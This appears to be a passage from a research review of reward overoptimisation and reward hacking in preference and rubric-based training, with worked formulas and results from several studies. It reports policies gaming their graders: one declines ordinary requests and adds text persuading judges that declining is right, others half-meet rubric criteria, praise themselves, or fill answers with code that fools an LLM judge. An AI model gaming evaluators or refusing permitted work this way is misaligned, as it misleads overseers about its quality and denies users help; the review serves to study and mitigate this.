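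The paper prints the answers that best-of-n selection chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy of 12 million parameters:

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
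| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n grows. The gold score rises and falls irregularly on a single question and forms a smooth curve only when averaged over many questions.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n selection, the divergence depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. It is 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. The curves that fitted the measurements were

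best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d).

The original policy scores 0. The coefficient α sets how much the policy gains from the proxy, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd ln d is α − β ln d − β. This is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β exp(α/β − 1).

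Invented values illustrate the difference between the two curves. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which requires choosing from about 1,400 answers per prompt. The policy would lose its whole gain at d = 5, which would require about 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can reach large divergences without sampling so many answers, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, its gold score peaks at a divergence of 55 and returns to zero at about 400.

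The exponential also makes the peak in reinforcement learning hard to predict. If β is 0.18 instead of 0.2, the divergence at the peak is 106 instead of 55. To stop training at the peak, a developer would need to know β very accurately, but measuring it requires gold scores, which a real project doesn't have.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable because it can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

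The two methods can't be compared by how far they diverge from the original policy. Reinforcement learning diverges much further for the same improvement, partly because it also changes things that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although the gold score peaked higher with reinforcement learning.

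### What moves the peak

Training against larger proxies produced higher peak scores on the true standard. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as they grew. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, so a larger proxy seems to help mainly by failing less often on unfamiliar answers.

More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of all sizes predicted the gold standard's choices hardly better than chance. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas training it on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

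Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found little sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's weaknesses sooner. Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but it started from a higher score. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were far weaker than current ones. Gao and colleagues expected the curves to break down for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its proxy.

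Gao and colleagues also tried KL penalties of various strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to where it started, but at any given distance the gold score was the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, in that it could end the policy's movement before the gold score fell but couldn't raise the peak score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

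### Preference training without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely, and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original policy. Even without a separate reward model to exploit, the trained policy implies a reward for every answer, proportional to ln(new probability / original probability), and that implied reward can be wrong in the same ways as an explicit one.

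Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 stood in for the gold standard by comparing the models' summaries with human-written ones. With all three methods, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries more often at first, then less often, as training moved the models further from the originals. Runs that allowed large changes to the model often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

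Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. A simple quadratic in d also fitted them well, so the data don't confirm the curve's exact form. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. But in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

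### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. It treats the gold scores of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the answers relevant. The original policy chooses among these without regard to quality. A developer has M comparisons and allows the new policy a KL divergence of at most K. Then

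expected gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

The K part holds because raising the average of a normal distribution by g standard deviations takes a divergence of at least g²/2. A divergence limit of 2 therefore allows a rise of at most 2 standard deviations, and a limit of 8 allows at most 4.

The other part concerns what the data can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, whose expected score is just the average. Only about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. Even someone who knew their exact scores could do no better than pick the best one. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of picking an answer outside the data.)

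To show that a policy can come close to this ceiling, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer that its budget allows. When K and the amount of data are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. If the comparisons are noisy, ranking the answers by win rate gives practically the same result.

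If p is 0.001 and a developer has 100,000 comparisons, the data support a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations. Increasing the divergence beyond about 5.3, which best-of-n selection reaches at about 540 answers, can't raise that limit. With a million comparisons, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations and the corresponding n is about 5,400. Ten times the data thus justifies choosing from ten times as many answers but raises the limit by only about 20%.

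This suggests stopping training at a divergence that grows in step with ln(pM). Aouad and colleagues advise against letting it grow more slowly, which wastes data, or faster, which risks overoptimisation. But nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, so the rule can be used to work out how the stopping point should move as data accumulate, but not where it is.

The theorem doesn't predict a fall in quality either. Its construction uses the best possible estimate of each answer's gold score, given the comparisons. Optimising harder against that estimate eventually stops helping but never hurts on average. A trained reward model gives a worse estimate, which is presumably why quality declines in experiments.

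Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold standard of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any level of optimisation.

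With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. The benefit of extra comparisons therefore shrinks very quickly. The exact form is less certain, because ln M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, about a third of which were wrong, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies, the square root of ln M fitted better.

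These experiments reweighted or selected existing answers rather than training a policy, so they don't show whether the stopping rule holds in reinforcement learning. They also added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so part of the benefit may have come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

### Ensembles and other remedies

A single reward model may give a bad answer a very high score, but several reward models are less likely to make the same mistake. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a reward model on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

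score = average − λ × variance.

Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and all give another answer a 3. The first answer has the higher average, 4 to 3, because of a single outlier. Ranking by the lowest score instead puts the second answer ahead, 3 to 2. With λ = 0.5, the disagreement penalty reduces the first answer's score from 4 to −4 and leaves the second at 3.

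Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the plain average led to overoptimisation, but the lowest score and the disagreement penalty did not. The final gold score was about 75% higher than with a single reward model, compared with about 30% higher when no labels were flipped.

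Reinforcement learning was a harder test, in which both cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with hardly any loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 for the same protection, and the resulting policy was much worse. A KL penalty may therefore be more useful alongside an ensemble than Gao and colleagues' results with a single proxy suggest.

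Five reward models also take about five times as much compute to run as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) finds that a single model with three output layers, each producing its own score, reaches gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

Ensembles can't protect against a mistake that all their members share. If the longer answer won most of the comparisons, all five models will probably reward length, and their agreement will make the score look reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, conclude in a 2023 paper that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

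*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists other approaches, including new training objectives for reward models and the collection of fresh preferences during training. Fresh preferences address the problem directly, because the reward model learns from the answers that the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated what this could achieve. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gold score is

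k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The last term, βd ln k, is the gain from retraining. In the earlier example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, four rounds would raise the gold score at the old peak from about 1.5 to 3.5. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and implies that gains grow without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues left testing it to later work.

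### Judges that reason before they score

A language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score should be harder to fool than one that gives the score immediately. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested this using gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. That model scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave only a score. Others first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning and were then trained with a reward for matching its scores.

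The researchers trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges. Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason eventually got high scores from that judge and low scores from the gold standard. Larger judges delayed the decline in gold-standard scores and raised their peak, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but neither a judge of 14 billion parameters nor KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 prevented the decline.

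With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Based on the scores alone, using reasoning judges seemed to have worked.

The researchers then read 100 answers from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller models. Every answer declined an ordinary request and added text designed to convince a judge that declining was the right response. The judges' instructions already warned against such manipulation, and the gold-standard judge still gave high scores after several attempts to strengthen the warnings.

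The same strategy worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The policy had a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, higher than much more capable models such as Gemini 2.5, and 39.1% on the hard prompts, which are mostly about programming and mathematics. A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 90.8% and 86.2% respectively by similar means. The Qwen policies trained in the same way as the first one scored much lower on the benchmark, so this training doesn't always produce the strategy to the same degree.

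The judges' accuracy before training did not predict the later problems. Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores agreed with the gold standard's on a fixed set of answers. On their scale, 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold score by the end of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold standard | 89.7 | Fell |
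| 4B, reasoning, without imitating the gold standard | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold standard | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold standard | 85.9 | Rose, through misleading answers |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold standard | 89.3 | Rose, through misleading answers |

The judge with the highest agreement was one of those that the policy exploited while doing worse by the gold standard. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally hard to exploit. That may be true of reward models of the same type, but it clearly doesn't extend to judges that work in different ways.

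Unlike the others, the last two judges had learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning is essential for a high gold score. This is probably because the judges also picked up the gold standard's blind spots, so a policy that learned to mislead the judge could mislead the gold standard too. The other policies exploited weaknesses that the gold standard didn't share, so its scores revealed the exploitation.

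Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got the opposite result for judges that reason. They trained creative-writing policies against judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and used a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed answers, but those that gave only a verdict produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. An earlier, less accurate version of the same reasoning judge also sometimes trained a better policy than a later version.

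The two studies may be compatible. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning didn't prevent the gold score from falling. But Raychev and colleagues trained their non-reasoning judges with a different method, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. In both studies, accuracy on fixed answers was a poor way to choose between judges for training.

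### When the gold standard is wrong

All these experiments treat the gold standard's score as the measure of true quality. In the riddle example, Gao and colleagues' gold standard gave "A sponge" 0.48 and the pothole answer 0.55, so the experiment counts the pothole answer as an improvement. The design measures how badly the proxy imitates the gold standard, but not whether the gold standard's scores match human judgments.

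Using a language model as the gold standard can distort the results in either direction. If the proxy and the gold standard share a weakness, such as a bias towards long answers, both scores rise as the policy exploits it, and the experiment understates the damage. Shared weaknesses are likely, since both are language models and the proxy learns from the gold standard's labels. If the gold standard has a quirk that people don't share, the gold score may fall partly because of answers that people would find just as good. Coste and colleagues note that several earlier projects with human raters reported signs of overoptimisation, though only anecdotally. The general pattern therefore probably isn't an artefact of using models, but the size and position of the peaks could be quite different with people.

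Human raters wouldn't judge every case correctly either, because they also reward what looks right. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI experiment in which people judged a robotic hand's attempts to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to appear to grasp the ball without doing so.

Scoring the answers with a second, unrelated model can expose a weakness in the training judges if the second model doesn't share it. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 came from a different model family than the training judges and was given different instructions and prompts, but it still scored the Llama policy's creative writing above Gemini 2.5's. A person who had asked for a short story would have seen immediately that the answer didn't contain one.

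## Experiments that train on rubrics and other partial checks

A rubric with a criterion such as "the answer contains a story" could have caught the policy that declined to write a short story, because its answer would have earned no credit on that criterion, however persuasive it was. But a policy trained on many small criteria can still go wrong in two ways.

Suppose a model writes letters of complaint to landlords, and one criterion requires the letter to say when the boiler broke and to set a deadline for the repair. The grader may mark this criterion as met when the letter sets no deadline, an error that a better grader would avoid. A letter may also meet every criterion but cite a law that doesn't exist. Even a perfect grader would give this letter full marks, because the rubric is missing a criterion against inventing laws.

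### Training with a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed an experiment to measure the two faults separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the policy's answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any difference between the grader's score and the panel's therefore came from their verdicts on individual criteria.

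The researchers first compared several possible graders with the panel's majority verdict, using the original model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject.

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | False positives, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
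| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The false-positive figures are percentages of all criteria, not just the unmet ones. If the answers failed 70% of the criteria, for example, the weak grader's 19.8% in science would mean it credited 28% of the unmet criteria.

The weak grader's score kept rising until almost the end of each training run, while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. With the strong grader, the grader's score and the panel's score stayed close together.

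### The exploitation rate

To see what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues listed, every 25 training steps, the criteria that the grader now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. If the grader newly credits 40 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel judge accepts it.

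| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that the whole panel judged unmet. Larger policies did no better on this measure, although the panel scored them higher overall. For the policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

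The rate is a share, so it can rise either because the grader makes more errors or because the policy makes fewer real improvements. The panel's score had levelled off, which suggests that real improvements had become rare.

Some of what the panel counted as exploitation under the strong grader may be the panel's own error. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, and the panel members matched the experts about as well as the strong grader did. The panel members had macro F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, and the strong grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.80 in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science.

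HealthBench provided a test with different prompts and criteria. The medical policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then declined to 0.277 by step 450. The decline erased about a fifth of the gain, although the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. The policy trained with the weak grader still finished well above the original model, so by this measure the later training wasted compute more than it undid earlier progress.

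### Three ways to earn credit wrongly

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort these cases, which fell into the three kinds of mistake described earlier for the medicine rubric. In 36% of cases, the grader credited a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29%, it credited a remark that was merely on the right topic.

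The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy therefore seems to have become better at writing answers that touch on many criteria without fully meeting them, rather than relying on a single trick like the lone bracket that fooled Huang and colleagues' judge. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should prevent some of this, but would make rubrics longer.

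### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Having three leading models mark every criterion at regular intervals is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable those answers were under the same policy, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it:

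gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it.

If the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. A policy that had fully learned the rubrics' criteria would write the same answers whether or not it saw the rubrics, so its gap would be zero.

With the strong grader, the gap narrowed until the end of training. With the weak one, it narrowed until about halfway through, then stalled or widened again. In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak grader's score alone would have given no reason to stop training.

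The signal works because the policy writes much better answers when the rubric is in its prompt. Before training, the panel gave the policy's medical answers 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. But the gap measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect problems that the rubric leaves out.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such problems in the medical policy trained with the strong grader by having the panel compare its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

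| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics' emphasis on what to include probably explains much of this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style, and only 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could mislead someone. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 28% to 42%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. The largest rise was for safety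 disclaimers, from 26% to 60%, and a policy can earn many of those points by adding the same sentence to every answer.

The answers also contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria about what to include tended to have more false claims, but not a larger share of false claims.

That matters because the judges' instructions without the rubric favored shorter answers. They listed conciseness as a quality to rate and told the judges to count false claims, so a longer answer with the same error rate would lose marks both for its length and for containing more false claims. A patient who wants thorough information might still prefer the longer answer, and the comparison included no patients or doctors. The result shows that the rubrics and the judges' general instructions reward different things,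 but it is weaker evidence about which answers are more useful to people.

Replacing the weak grader with the strong one reduced the drop in the overall rating from about 2.3 points to 1 in medicine and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science. Even with the strong grader, the policy trained on science won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

On HealthBench prompts, the medical policy's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller drop to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid. But the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings didn't use them. A likelier explanation is that the policy's answers to these prompts grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

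### Planting a known bias in the judge

A real grader has many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. They trained a policy of 4 billion parameters with the reward

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b,

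where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was a set of words, a blessing such as a good wish for the reader, a fixed layout, or praise of the answer itself. Because the researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, they could identify the step at which the policy began to pursue the bonus instead.

| Training task | Planted bias | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
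|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

In two other settings, blessings in instruction-following and the fixed layout in health, the policy did not exploit the bias during the experiment.

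The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones have it, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. Within each task, exploitation began sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when good answers often contain the feature, rewarding them makes the feature more common, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so learning the task at first discouraged it. There were only six runs, but the pattern suggests that a policy will exploit a bias soonest when the feature it rewards resembles quality, which is also when a developer is least likely to notice the bias.

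Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread quickly, its frequency rising by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The fixed layout was the exception. When asked directly to use it, the original model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The damage also depended on the bias. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policies that exploited words and blessings still improved, to 44.4 and 43.2, but the one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. In the instruction-following runs, the self-praising policy had the lowest score on a separate test of following instructions, 23.7 against 33.3 for the policy trained without a bias. Yet it beat that policy 10.5 to 8.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen the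 policy that was worse at following instructions.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches a training record for signs of exploitation by comparing answers from different stages. It had access to the total score but not the separate bonus. In five of the six runs, it placed the start of exploitation within 16 steps of the researchers' own estimate, and in the sixth it was 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors, which examined steps individually, each missed three of the six runs. But a habit of half-meeting criteria would be harder to find than a planted phrase, which is easy to search for once someone suspects it.

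### Dropping criteria at random

If a policy learns shortcuts because it is always scored on the same criteria, changing the criteria might make those shortcuts less reliable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always leaving at least three. They scored all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

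Suppose two answers each score 4 points above their group's average under the full rubric. The first gets its lead from one criterion worth 4 points, and the second from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Dropping criteria therefore adds more noise to the reward for an answer that depends on one criterion. Noise slows learning, but the shortcut keeps the same average advantage relative to other answers, so this calculation gives no reason to expect dropout to eliminate it.

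Yang and colleagues trained policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold standard on different prompts. Without dropout, the largest medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. In science, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

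Dropping 30% of the criteria reduced the fall in science scores to 18.0 points, and dropping 50% reduced it to 16.4. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the 50% version scored 57.4% on the gold standard, compared with 50.4% without dropout. The gain in medicine was smaller, from 28.2% to 30.1%, and dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Peak scores changed little, so dropout mainly slowed the decline that followed.

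Nearly all these results come from single runs. In the one repeated setting, dropping half the criteria for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy gave 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, while training without dropout gave 23.2%. A difference that large between runs could account for most of the gains in medicine, though it is less likely to explain the 7-point gain in science.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping whole groups. In their main comparisons, this improved the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and all three model sizes. The largest gain was in the repeated medical setting, but in the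 earlier pair of runs there, the score was lower with groups (25.1%) than without (26.2%).

Dropout makes it harder for the policy to rely on the criteria in the rubric, but it doesn't add missing ones. If no criterion penalizes inventing a law, the policy can still invent one without losing reward, even when half the criteria are dropped.

### Repairing and rewriting the rubric

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search for gaps in a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but contains a serious defect. If the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the revision has preserved the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven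 rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only whether the answer named Paris. An answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks, so the revised rubric added a check for that mistake. In another, a criterion required a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition had to contain, so a wrong definition passed. The revised criterion included the required meaning.

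The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Repair raised average accuracy across nine sets from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The repaired rubrics contained hardly any more criteria than the originals, so the improvement came mostly from better wording and choice of criteria.

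Repair also helped in training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a 3-billion-parameter policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% after training on repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, a stronger policy, the rates were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. These tests compare finished policies, so they don't show whether repair prevents the rise and fall that appears during long training. *Rubric Armor* describes its evidence on reward hacking as indirect.

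A policy may also find an exploit that the attacking model missed. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* therefore updates the rubric during training, using comparisons between answers to write new criteria. If the policy starts adding three disclaimers to every reply, a comparison with a plainer reply could produce a criterion against needless disclaimers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest such updates, targeted negative criteria and changes to the weights to address the gaps they found.

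Rewriting the criteria fixes only the faults that the comparing model detects. Liu and colleagues' policy received high scores when it declined requests, so nothing would have prompted the judges that gave those scores to write a criterion against declining. Each revision also changes what the score means. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 might reflect better answers or easier criteria, so developers still need a fixed outside standard to measure progress.

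### One learned judgement in a mostly rule-based check

When a program handles most of a check and leaves only a small part to a language model, a policy may concentrate on that part. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports this from training an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software. The tasks take place on a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. The check compares every action that changes something on the phone with a reference list. Fixed rules decide whether the agent used the right tools, replied to the right email and acted in the right order and at the right time. An LLM judge decides only whether flexible text, such as the content of a message, matches the reference.

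In search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live, the check examines only the agent's final message, so the rules have little to test and the outcome depends mostly on the judge. During training, the agent learned to fill its final message with increasingly complicated code. The judge could not handle this code and accepted wrong answers.

Froger and colleagues added a check on the text's style, which stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments. The check is another question put to the LLM judge, so the process still depends on that judge.

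On 450 runs that people had labelled, the check that combined rules with an LLM judge agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for an LLM judge alone. These figures are averages over many kinds of task, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the combined check is on tasks where the judge decides almost everything.

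## Experiments that train on tests and answer matching that contain errors

The agent in the phone simulation exploited the LLM judge, not the fixed rules. But a check that uses only fixed rules still makes mistakes, and these can also spoil training if the policy learns to trigger them.

### Random errors in unit tests

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models on 374 short Python exercises and deliberately corrupted the test results. Their main model, Qwen3 8B, wrote 16 programs per exercise, and three unit tests checked each program. Each time an exercise came up, there was a probability p that the training program would swap passes and failures in every test result for all 16 programs.

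The researchers then scored the model on 90 other exercises with uncorrupted tests. The score was the average share of tests passed, counting any answer without a properly marked block of code as −0.25. Each row below averages three or four training runs.

| Error rate p | Highest score during training | Average at two fixed late points |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.487 | – |
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.890 |
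| 5% | 0.888 | 0.882 |
| 20% | 0.896 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.817 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.599 | 0.355 |

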